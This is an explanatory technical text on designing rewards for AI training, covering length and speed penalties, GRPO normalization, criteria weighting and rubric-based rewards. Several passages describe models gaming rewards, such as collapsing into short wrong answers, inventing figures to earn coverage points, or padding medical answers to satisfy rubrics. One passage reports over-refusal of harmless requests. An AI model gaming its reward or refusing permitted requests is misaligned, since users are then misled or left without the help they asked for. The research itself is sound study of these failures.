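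A weight of 0.001 on speed is small enough that coverage always comes first and speed only breaks ties. This most closely matches the literal reading of "I prefer it fast", which is that faster is better when all else is equal.

A budget fixes the average time and lets the price adjust. Suppose the designer raises the price whenever recent runs average more than 6 minutes and lowers it whenever they average less. Below 0.075, the system writes only full summaries, which take 10 minutes, so the price rises. Above 0.075, it writes only partial ones, which take 2 minutes, so the price falls. The price settles near 0.075, where an equal mix of full and partial summaries averages 6 minutes. When reports differ in difficulty, the same price leads the system to spend more time on those where an extra minute helps most. *LACONIC* (2026) trained a language model with an adjustable price of this kind.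 With budgets from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, the average answer length settled near the budget each time, and the designer didn't have to search for the right price.

*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) uses a hard limit instead. In one set-up, a model must solve three problems within 5,120 tokens. There is no penalty per token, but a model that uses too many on the first problem may run out before it finishes the third. The paper reports that this works substantially better than explicit length penalties, and that the model stays concise when given one problem at a time.

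### Deciding when to stop

A system that saves each part as it goes can also decide during the run whether to continue. Computer scientists studied this decision in the 1980s, when Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term *anytime algorithm* for a program that can stop at any moment and return an answer that improves the longer it runs. Its performance profile is a curve of expected quality against time. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, weighed the benefit of further computation against the drawbacks of acting on a partial result, and used knowledge of what the user values to settle the trade-off. Shlomo Zilberstein later separated programs that can stop at any time, such as a summarizer that saves each part, from those that must be given their time limit before they start, such as a summarizer that writes everything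 in the last minute.

In this theory, the utility of an answer depends on its quality and on when it arrives. If each minute of delay lowers utility by a fixed amount c, the utility after t minutes is Q(t) − ct, where Q(t) is the performance profile. The system should keep working while another minute would raise quality by more than c, and stop when it would raise quality by less.

The rule can fail if gains don't shrink over time. Suppose the user values the first four easy parts at 0.4 in total, the other four at 0.1 in total, and each hard part at 0.25. The system does the first four easy parts in 2 minutes, for a net value of 0.4 − 0.12 = 0.28. The next four would add 0.05 per minute, less than the 0.06 deducted per minute, so under the rule the system stops. But the full summary would have a net value of 0.4, because the hard parts add 0.083 per minute. The system can avoid this mistake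 by doing the parts with the highest gain per minute first.

| Work finished | Minutes | Content | Content minus time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four easy parts | 2 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| And one hard part | 5 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| And the other hard part | 8 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| And the last four easy parts | 10 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The rule now stops after 8 minutes, which gives the best result, and the summary contains both main findings. The system has to look ahead one whole part at a time, because the first minute spent on a hard part brings no benefit by itself.

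All this requires a performance profile, and the system may not know how much a given report will improve with each minute of work. Many earlier methods needed a lot of advance work to estimate the profile. In *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein proposed predicting the algorithm's performance while it runs.

A language model trained with a penalty per token has to learn when to stop from its rewards. The report on *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) analyses training in these terms. The user sets an effort level b, and the penalty per token falls exponentially as b rises: k = k₀e^(−(b − b_min)/τ), where k₀ is the penalty at the lowest level, b_min, and τ controls how quickly it falls. Suppose the chance of having solved a problem after ℓ tokens is 1 − e^(−ℓ/L), where a larger L means a harder problem. One more token raises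 that chance by about e^(−ℓ/L)/L. The best stopping point is where this gain equals the penalty, at ℓ = L × ln(1/(kL)). Each halving of the penalty then adds the same number of tokens, so length rises steadily with effort. The total penalty is capped, however, so a run that has passed the cap has no incentive to stop.

### Length penalties in reasoning models

The largest body of evidence on paying for speed concerns reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Designers of these models usually put the price on tokens. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, set out the formulas of several methods, including three well-known ones from 2025. In all three, the reward is R + λS, where R is the reward for the task (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one in the simplest case), λ is the strength of the length term, and S depends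 on the length ℓ:

- L1 uses S = −|ℓ − ℓ_T|, where ℓ_T is a target length. The prompt states it, in words such as "Think for n tokens", according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).
- DAPO uses a soft deadline. S is 0 up to a length of ℓ_T − ℓ_C, falls in a straight line to −1 at ℓ_T, and stays there.
- Kimi k1.5 compares answers to the same question. Let x be 0 for the shortest answer and 1 for the longest. A right answer gets S = 0.5 − x. A wrong one gets 0.5 − x or 0, whichever is lower.

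L1 penalizes an answer as much for being too short as for being too long, so it suits a user who wants a particular length rather than one who wants a fast answer. Under the Kimi formula, a wrong answer gains nothing for being short but still loses points for being long.

Li and colleagues tried to train a model with the Kimi formula, and the training collapsed. They blame the addition sign. When length is a separate term, a model can raise its reward by writing less, whether or not it solves the problem. In their tests, an additive term reduced performance at every strength they tried. Their own method, GR³, multiplies instead:

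reward = R / (1 + αℓ/ℓ̄),

where ℓ̄ is the average length of the sampled answers and α is 0.33. A right answer of average length earns 0.75 and one twice as long earns 0.60, while a wrong answer earns 0 at any length. The formula assumes that R is never negative. With the summarizer's −3, a wrong summary of average length would get −2.3 and one twice as long −1.8, so longer errors would be better, as they are with discounting.

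Another method, ACOER, adds a bonus for brevity only when the answer is correct. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) tested it on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The GR³ results below are for a model with 7 billion. AIME is a hard mathematics competition, MATH-500 is a set of mostly easier mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. Each cell gives the accuracy or score and the average number of tokens.

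| Method and test | Before training | Trained without a length term | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR³, AIME 2024 | 52.4%, 13,213 | 57.1%, 11,079 | 60.1%, 7,923 |
| GR³, MATH-500 | 92.1%, 3,994 | 92.1%, 5,006 | 94.0%, 1,764 |
| GR³, LiveCodeBench | 37.7%, 11,496 | 42.4%, 10,956 | 41.6%, 7,504 |
| ACOER, MATH-500 | 88.8%, 5,553 | 88.8%, 4,091 | 88.4%, 2,134 |

The fair comparison is between the last two columns, because training on the task changes accuracy and length by itself. Ordinary training would have produced 26 percentage points of the 62% reduction in tokens under ACOER. Even so, both methods saved many tokens with little or no loss of accuracy.

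Cutting tokens is more likely to lower accuracy on hard problems. Li and colleagues also tested four existing models that other teams had trained to be brief. On the harder test, AIME 2024, all four scored between 0.7 and 4.5 points below the model they started from. On MATH-500, two of the four scored slightly above it while using well under half the tokens. ACOER shows the same pattern within MATH-500. On the easiest problems it cut tokens by 79% with no change in accuracy, but on the hardest ones accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. The summarizer's user would notice such a drop, because the hard parts of the report hold the main findings.

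Some methods therefore vary the penalty by problem. The survey describes the Adaptive Length Penalty, which estimates a problem's difficulty from the share of sampled answers that are right and penalizes each token more on easy problems. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) similarly adjusts the weight on saved budget to how often sampled answers are right, for a model that searches for information. Other methods vary the penalty within an answer. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures how much each reasoning step raises the model's probability of the correct answer and puts most of the penalty on steps that contribute little. It reports answers 64.3% shorter on average, with accuracy 5.7% higher than the original model's.

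### How GRPO magnifies a small speed term

A tie-breaker of 0.001 per minute looks harmless. It is harmless if training works with the rewards as the designer wrote them, but GRPO rescales them within each group of sampled answers. Each answer gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training makes it more or less likely:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the summarizer writes four equally good summaries of a short report in 1, 2, 3 and 4 minutes, with a penalty of 0.01 per minute. The rewards are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96. Their average is 0.975 and their standard deviation is about 0.0112, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. With a penalty of 1 per minute, the rewards would be 1 apart, as in 4, 3, 2 and 1. Those have an average of 2.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.12, which gives the same advantages, so a penalty of 0.01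 pushes the system towards speed as hard as a penalty of 1 would.

This happens only when the answers tie on quality. Suppose one of four summaries is right and takes 10 minutes, and the others are wrong and take 2, 4 and 6. The rewards are 0.90, −3.02, −3.04 and −3.06. The gap between right and wrong accounts for most of the standard deviation, and the advantages are 1.73, −0.57, −0.58 and −0.59. Two extra minutes change the advantage by 0.01, compared with 0.89 for one minute in the tied group.

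*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that when a group has only two answers, normalization discards the size of the difference between their rewards and keeps only its sign. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two yes-or-no rewards, so an answer can score 0, 1 or 2 in total. Pairs scoring 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2 all produce the same advantages, even though one answer in the 0 and 2 pair is better on both rewards.

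Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested whether a smaller weight helps. The agents carried out tasks in a text-based household simulation, and a small extra reward encouraged them to predict what they would observe next. This reward was unrelated to speed, but the same algebra applies. In groups where every attempt fails, the extra reward supplies most of the differences, and its weight cancels out. Training collapsed at all three weights tested (0.1, 0.03 and 0.01), ending with success rates of 1% or less. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored success to the level reached without the extra reward.

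### When every answer is wrong

If the summarizer produces a group of four wrong summaries in 2, 4, 6 and 8 minutes, they earn rewards of −3.02, −3.04, −3.06 and −3.08. The fastest gets an advantage of 1.34, so training makes it more likely, although it is as wrong as the others. This can happen repeatedly on a difficult report, and the system then learns to produce wrong summaries faster, possibly by cutting the time it needed to read the hard parts.

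Lee and colleagues observed this type of collapse in mathematics. One of their rewards was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.3 × ℓ/L in both cases, where ℓ was the answer's length and L the maximum length. After 400 training steps, the results looked good. Answers were 41% shorter, and accuracy on MATH-500 had fallen only from 88.8% to 86.8%. After 1,200 steps, the average answer had shrunk from 5,553 tokens to 561, accuracy on MATH-500 was down to 68.0%, and the model got none of 30 problems from AIME 2025 right.

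Across the study, all eight runs with a continuous length term on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of six runs without it. This is a strong pattern for a single small model, but parts of the explanation are doubtful. Lee and colleagues report that a weight of only 0.01 on wrong answers caused a collapse. The formula they print for that run subtracts 0.01 × (1 − ℓ/L), which would favour longer wrong answers, but their explanation assumes that shorter ones get more reward. They also argue that advantages grow without limit as the answers in a group approach the same length. Normalization prevents this, since with two answers the advantages stay at 1 and −1 however close the lengths are. The problem is instead that the pressure never eases, because a difference of ten tokens counts as much as a difference of a thousand.

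The same is true when every answer is right. Two runs rewarded brevity only for right answers and differed only in their random starting conditions. In one, accuracy fell to 59.6% and the average length to 591 tokens. The other finished at 84.4% accuracy with an average of 2,255 tokens.

### Keeping the speed term in proportion

The most common remedy is to leave length out of the reward for wrong answers. When every answer in a group is wrong, they all get the same reward, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from that group. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common form of this reward, 1 − γℓ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, where γ is now the penalty per token. The penalty has to be small enough that even the longest right answer earns more than a wrong one. At 0.0001 per token, a right answer of 12,000 tokens earns −0.2, less than a wrong one. *Double-Rollout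 Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) avoids this by raising the reward for short, reliably right answers and never lowering it for long ones. *HMPO* (2026) instead gives 0 to a right answer that exceeds its budget, so the reward doesn't distinguish it from a wrong answer.

Since rewarding only right answers did not prevent every collapse, ACOER also adjusts the bonus during training. The bonus's weight starts at 0.02 and grows by 2% at a time, but shrinks by 5% instead if accuracy has dropped by 2 points or more over the last 100 steps. The length that counts as short also changes with the lengths of the model's recent right answers, down to a lower limit.

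*FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small model trained to write code, discards tied groups, those in which every answer gets the same task reward, before applying the length term. In the remaining groups, a successful run earns the full reward of 1 if it uses at most N tokens, and 1 − α ln(n/N) if it uses a larger number n. The penalty for each further token shrinks as the run gets longer, so a very long success scores not much worse than a long one. For the summarizer, discarding tied groups would keep the effect of a tie-breaker small, but the system would also learn little about speed from reports it always summarizes correctly, where saving time is safest.

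A designer can also change the divisor. *TRiMS* (2026) divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch of questions instead of the group's. If the batch contains right and wrong summaries and has a standard deviation of 1.7, the fastest of the four wrong summaries gets an advantage of 0.03/1.7, or about 0.02, instead of 1.34. Dropping the division has had mixed results. It restored normal training in Wang's experiments, and *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that it improved quality and variety when a learned and somewhat noisy reward model scored the answers. But when Liu and colleagues tried it on a task with one reward for using software tools correctly and another for the output format, the model never learned the format.

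The paper's own method, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results. The designer's weight multiplies the normalized score, so a speed term with a weight of 0.01 stays about a hundred times smaller than the quality term, even in groups that tie on quality. A final rescaling covers the whole batch, so the speed term could grow again only if nearly every group in the batch tied on quality.

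Weights can fail for another reason. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with one point for a right answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight of the length point from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and only 0.25 made a clear difference. Cancelled weights can't fully explain this, because it also happened with GDPO. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that writing less is much easier than solving competition problems, so the model learns to do that first. They then awarded the length point only for right answers. The table shows the results on AIME.

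| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length point for any answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, length point for right answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length point for any answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, length point for right answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last version was more accurate than the original model, and it still brought most answers under the limit. Reserving the length point for right answers also made the point's weight useful again. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily raised the share of long answers, so a designer could use it to set how much accuracy to give up for speed.

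## Combining several preferences into one reward

Penalizing time changes what the system covers as well as how quickly it works. Suppose the designer adds 0.1 to the reward for each part of the report the summary covers and subtracts 0.05 per minute, rounded down from the user's 0.06. An easy part takes half a minute, so it raises the reward by 0.1 − 0.025 = 0.075. A hard part takes three minutes, so it lowers the reward by 0.05. A summary of only the eight easy parts scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while the full summary scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Training therefore teaches the system to leave out the two hard parts, which contain the main findings, even though the reward per part and the penalty per minute each look reasonable on their own.

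### Two repairs

The designer could add a gate, a condition that must be met before other criteria add to the reward. Here, the system would get no credit for content unless the summary covers both hard parts. The designer could instead change the weights, giving 0.3 for each hard part and 0.05 for each easy one. The table shows the reward for each output after subtracting the time penalty.

| Output | Minutes | 0.1 per part | With the gate | With new weights |
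|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Eight easy parts | 4 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Four easy parts | 2 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Two hard parts only | 6 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.30 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the gate, the full summary scores highest, but a partial summary of the easy parts now scores lower than an empty page. If the system can't finish the hard parts of a report, it will return nothing, which contradicts the user's first sentence. Subtracting the time penalty only when the gate is open would raise the partial summary's score to just 0, the same as the empty page's.

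The new weights also make the full summary best and keep the four-part summary above the empty page. But four easy parts are now worth only 0.2 before the time penalty, and the user's answer to the standard gamble put them at 0.4. No weights can reach 0.4 if all easy parts have the same weight. For the full summary to score higher than the eight easy parts alone, the hard parts must together add more than the 0.3 deducted for the six minutes they take. That leaves less than 0.7 for the eight easy parts, and so less than 0.35 for four of them.

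To keep the 0.4, the designer can give less reward for easy parts after the fourth, or use a cap instead of a gate. Suppose each part earns 0.1, but a summary that lacks either hard part can earn at most 0.4 for content. The full summary then earns 0.5, a summary with only four easy parts earns 0.3, and one with only eight easy parts earns 0.2.

### The main ways to combine criteria

Let sᵢ be an output's score on criterion i, with 1 for met and 0 for not met, and let wᵢ be the criterion's weight. Designers mostly choose among five rules:

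- A weighted sum adds the points: R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.
- Grouping pays for a set of criteria only if all of them hold. If group k has total weight Wₖ, then R = Σₖ Wₖ × (the product of all sᵢ in group k).
- A gate multiplies the whole sum: R = g × (w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ), where g is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.
- Strict priority compares the lists (s₁, s₂, …) in order, so a later criterion only breaks ties.
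- A constraint sets a minimum for one criterion and maximizes the rest: maximize E[R] subject to E[sⱼ] ≥ b.

A weighted sum allows compensation, meaning that points earned on some criteria can make up for failure on another. This suits preferences the user would trade against each other, such as coverage and speed, but it is risky for accuracy. Suppose the designer uses the new weights and subtracts 0.1 for each invented figure. The system could write the eight easy parts honestly in 4 minutes, then spend 1 minute making up two paragraphs for the hard parts, with one invented figure in each. That output would earn 1 − 0.2 − 0.25 = 0.55, more than the 0.50 for an honest full summary. If any invented figure instead makes the whole summary "wrong" and sets its content value to −3, coverage cannot make up for it.

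Grouping criteria changes which improvements raise the reward most. Suppose a group earns a reward of W only when both of its criteria are met, and the system meets them independently with probabilities a and b. The average reward is W × a × b, so raising a by 0.1 adds 0.1 × W × b. That is 0.09W if b is 0.9, but 0.01W if b is 0.1. The system therefore gains most by completing a group that is nearly complete, and little by meeting an easy criterion in a group it otherwise fails. In a weighted sum, the same improvement adds the same amount regardless of which other criteria the output meets.

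Grouping can also be too strict. If the designer puts the two hard parts in one group worth 0.6, a summary with only one of the main findings earns nothing for it and still loses 0.15 for the time. The designer should not use this rule for a user who would be glad to have just one of the findings.

A constraint applies to average behavior, and the designer can enforce it with an adjustable penalty, as with the time budget. A minimum accuracy of 99% allows errors in one summary out of a hundred, and those errors could all be in summaries of the most important reports.

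### Reading stated importance as a rate of exchange

Most of these rules still need weights, and users may offer them in words, such as "the main findings are three times as important as the rest". McGeachie (2007), in *The Local Geometry of Multiattribute Tradeoff Preferences*, interprets such a sentence as a statement about rates. One set of attributes is r times as important as another if the reward changes at least r times as fast with the first set as with the second. For a reward function u and sets G and H, this means

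Σ |∂u/∂x| over G ≥ r × Σ |∂u/∂x| over H.

In a weighted sum these rates are the weights, so the condition compares the total weight of each set.

The user's sentence still has two readings. If the two hard parts together weigh three times as much as the eight easy parts together, each hard part gets 0.375 and each easy part gets 0.031. If one hard part weighs three times as much as one easy part, each hard part gets 0.214 and each easy part gets 0.071. The full summary scores highest under both readings, but four easy parts add 0.125 under the first and 0.286 under the second, so the designer should ask which one the user meant.

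McGeachie considered a simpler reading, in which "r times better" means r times the value, but rejected it because the ratio depends on where zero is set. Under that reading, a full summary worth 1 is 2.5 times as good as a partial one worth 0.4. If every output gets an extra point, the values become 2 and 1.4, and the ratio falls to about 1.4 although no preference has changed. Rates don't have this problem, because adding a constant doesn't change them.

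The weights depend on the units. With content on a scale from 0 to 1 and time in minutes, the weights are 1 and 0.05, so content seems twenty times as important as speed. With time in hours, the weight on time becomes 3, and speed seems three times as important as content, although the reward is the same. A remark like "content matters more than speed" therefore can't be turned into a usable number until someone states how much content is being compared with how much time.

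People also tend to neglect the range of values on offer. In McGeachie's example, a person compares jobs by salary and time off. If salaries run only from $44,000 to $45,000, salary should hardly affect the choice, but if they run from $35,000 to $55,000, it should matter a lot. Someone asked for the "importance of salary" in general may give the same answer in both cases.

Swing weighting reduces this error by asking about specific changes. The user imagines the worst possible output, an empty page after 10 minutes, and picks the single improvement they would want most. That improvement gets 100 points, and the user scores the others relative to it. Suppose adding both hard parts gets 100, cutting the wait from 10 minutes to none gets 83, and adding all eight easy parts gets 67. These scores become about 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 when scaled so that all the content is worth 1. That gives 0.3 per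 hard part, 0.05 per minute and 0.05 per easy part, the same numbers as in the second repair.

Another method, SMARTER, needs only a ranking from the user. With k attributes, the one ranked i-th gets the weight (1/k) × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/k). If the user ranks the main findings first, speed second and the easy parts third, the weights are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. Each easy part adds 0.11/8, or about 0.014, to the reward, and the half minute it takes subtracts exactly as much. The system would have no reason to write any of the easy parts, even though the user never asked it to skip them. A ranking is easier to give than numbers, but the user hasn't seen the weights that the formula produces from it.

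Assigning weights directly is difficult because few people can foresee all the consequences of the numbers they choose. McGeachie calls this the "magic number" problem. In one study he cites, 30% of people picked a different attribute as most important when the questioning method changed. A designer should therefore check any set of weights by showing the user what it implies, for example that eight easy parts would outscore a full summary.

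### Fitting weights to comparisons

The designer can also infer the weights from the user's choices between outputs, instead of asking about importance. If the user prefers output A to output B, the weights must satisfy R(A) > R(B). For a weighted sum, this is a linear inequality, so it can be solved together with any others by a linear program, which maximizes or minimizes a linear quantity within linear limits. McGeachie describes several decision-support methods that work this way, including UTA (1982) and PAIRS, which lets users give a range for each weight instead of an exact number.

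For the summarizer, let h be the weight of a hard part and e the weight of an easy one, with 2h + 8e = 1 and a price of 0.05 per minute. The user makes two choices:

- Full over the eight easy parts, which requires 2h > 0.3.
- Four easy parts over an empty page, which requires 4e > 0.1.

Any e between 0.025 and 0.0875 satisfies both preferences. The designer can choose a value by making the smaller of the two leads as large as possible. The program then returns h = 0.233 and e = 0.067, and each preferred output leads by 0.167. The leads are equal because of the designer's rule; the user never said the two preferences were equally strong.

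The Bradley-Terry model instead uses how often people choose each option. It gives the probability that someone picks A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))),

where e is here the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If A leads by 1, people pick it 73% of the time, and if it leads by 2, they pick it 88% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

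Suppose the user makes each of the two choices above on many reports and picks the full summary 80% of the time and the four easy parts 60% of the time. The leads are then ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so the first preference is about 3.4 times as strong as the second. The leads in the second repair were 0.3 and 0.1, a ratio of 3, so those weights fit the choices fairly well apart from the unit. But if a user always prefers a partial summary to an empty page, every increase in that lead makes the data more probable, so the weights keep growing until the designer restricts them.

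If every output takes its usual time, neither method can separate the effect of content from the effect of time, just as choices alone could not separate length from speed. A reward that gives 0.3 per hard part and 0.05 per easy part, with a penalty of 0.05 per minute, scores these outputs exactly like one that gives 0.15 per hard part and 0.025 per easy part, with no penalty for time. The linear program above avoided this problem because the user had already answered a question about waiting. Without that answer, the designer has to include pairs in which the same summary arrives at different times.

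### Fitting weights to ranked classes of answers

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) used comparisons to fit the weights of a reward for a chatbot's behaviour at OpenAI. They wanted the chatbot to refuse dangerous requests briefly and politely, and to answer harmless ones. Their system breaks this policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user's request". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true.

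Combinations of these statements sort the answers into five classes:

- ideal answers
- acceptable answers with flaws in style
- logical answers that do the wrong thing, such as refusing a harmless request
- answers that don't follow from the conversation
- answers with forbidden content

The total reward adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score from an existing reward model for helpfulness. To find the weights, the researchers generated four answers of different quality for each of about 6,700 prompts. For every pair in which answer a ranks above answer b, the fitting method charges a loss of

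max(0, 1 + R(b) − R(a)).

The loss is zero once the better answer scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. Fitting takes a few minutes on an ordinary laptop, and about 300 prompts per type of request were enough for a low error rate.

People familiar with the policy then judged the trained models' answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | Answers without forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused |
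|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained on human safety data was the safest but refused harmless requests far more often. An earlier version had refused every harmless request in the test set, because people had rated a refusal as the worse answer in too few comparisons. Rules let the designer penalize such refusals directly.

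Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights of the five classes by hand, with values from 1 for ideal answers down to −1 for forbidden content, and then with all of them ten times as large. Models trained with either set of weights generally refused more harmless requests than the model trained with fitted weights. Fitting takes into account the helpfulness score, which is also part of the total reward, while setting the weights by hand does not.

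Even so, the classes only rank the answers. The required lead is 1 for any pair, whether the worse answer has a small flaw in style or contains forbidden content. Adding a class between two others widens the required gap between them, as with the functions that counted steps in a graph.

### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric is a list of criteria in plain language, each with a weight. A language model judge decides whether an output meets each criterion. This allows training on tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer. Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining the two gave better results than either alone. For the summarizer, a program could measure the time and a rubric could cover clarity.

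Earlier researchers mostly used checklists to grade answers or prepare comparison data. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the checklist score itself as the reward. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, guided by a reference answer, and labelled each one by importance. The researchers gave "essential" criteria a weight of 1.0, "important" 0.7, "optional" 0.3 and "pitfall" 0.9. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, so it runs from 0 to 1.

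They also tested a version in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. This version did best overall. In one experiment, a model trained with it scored 35.9% on a set of questions from HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. A model trained on the judge's ratings without a rubric scored 23.9%, and one trained on ratings that compared its answers with a reference answer scored 31.7%.

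The importance labels made little difference. A model trained without them scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for one trained with the full rubric. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Weights affect what a system learns mainly when criteria compete, as the hard parts and speed do in the summarizer. If an answer can meet all the criteria at once, almost any positive weights favour the same answer.

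Gunjal and colleagues word pitfall criteria positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation", so an answer earns points for avoiding the mistake. Suppose the summarizer's rubric has four criteria: main findings (1.0), easy parts (0.7), clear headings (0.3) and no invented figures (0.9). An empty page meets only the last criterion and earns 0.9/2.9 = 0.31. A full summary with invented figures meets the other three and earns 2.0/2.9 = 0.69. A user who would rather have no summary than a wrong one would rank these two the other way, so this rubric needs a gate or a large penalty for errors.

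### What a weighted sum did to medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether compensation does harm in practice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical questions, using a weighted sum of rubric criteria as the reward. They then used a different judge to score its answers on two measures. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, the type of score the model was trained to raise. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly tells a patient to seek emergency care.

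Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers became about four times as long. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that question, one of which requires that wordy text not distract the user from a referral to emergency care.

A weighted sum adds points for each criterion separately, however easy it is to meet. A reminder to drink water may add as many points as a correct decision about urgency, but is much easier to produce. A model can therefore collect points for easy additions without getting the main decision right.

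The researchers' alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups before training. For one training question, from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, 32 criteria became four groups: recognizing an emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), expected examinations (36) and clear communication (20). A language model rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves. It also adds a failure clause describing a fault that cancels the group's credit, such as presenting the situation as non-urgent in the emergency group. The judge gives one verdict per group, and the reward is the combined weight of the groups the answer passes divided by the total weight of all groups.

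With this reward, coverage reached 35.0 and appropriateness 36.8. The model answered the question about the baby in 5,277 characters and met both criteria. ProRubric scored higher than the weighted sum on both measures, but its appropriateness was far below the untrained model's 54.1. In an 8-billion-parameter version, appropriateness was 29.5 with the weighted sum and 45.8 with ProRubric.

The researchers then changed one thing at a time. Each trained result in the table is an average over three training runs of the smaller model.

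| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
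| ProRubric with partial credit in each group | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Length alone doesn't explain the damage. Halving the limit made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness almost as low. When the researchers limited both trained models to 2,048 tokens, a judge that saw no rubric preferred ProRubric's medical answers in 83% of the pairs it could decide. A change that tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the credit for formatting and duplicates, and penalized needless tests didn't help either.

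The choice of judge affects the size of the loss but not its direction. Under a judge from the same family as the training judge, appropriateness fell by only 8.2 points. GPT-5.6-luna, from a third family, gave lower scores throughout: 33.7 for the untrained model, 20.3 for ProRubric and 14.4 for the weighted sum. The main judge agreed with individual physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect), though it was weaker on complex answers.

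Strict grouping is not essential, since partial credit and a single overall rating did about as well. None of these rewards scores each criterion separately and adds up the points. With a single group, however, all the answers got the same reward in about two thirds of the sampled sets, so GRPO could learn nothing from those sets.

### Testing the reward on edited answers

The researchers also looked for the fault without training any models. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases, edited them in ways that resembled the trained models' habits, and recorded how the reward changed. The figures are points on a scale of 100.

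| Edit | Weighted sum | Groups, wording unchanged | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer that drops the key advice and names one extra item scores about 6 points higher, if the two effects add. Paraphrasing changes the score by about 1 point, so differences of that size may mean nothing. ProRubric clearly penalizes the needless test, but it deducts only 2.2 points for deleting the key advice, about as much as an answer may gain by naming an item. This is possibly because the untrained answers had already failed many of the groups, so deleting more from them could not lower the score much further.

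A designer can run the same test on the summarizer's reward before training, using edits such as adding the heading of a part without its content, deleting a main finding or inserting a false figure. If adding an empty heading raises the reward by more than deleting a finding lowers it, the weights or groups need to change.

### Compensation or missing criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the weighted sum, but some of its results support another explanation. None of the original criteria covered staying on the question or leaving out irrelevant advice. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, training can damage a quality that the reward omits. The researchers added a criterion requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With the weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much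 as grouping the original criteria did. With ProRubric, appropriateness rose from 36.8 to 43.1.

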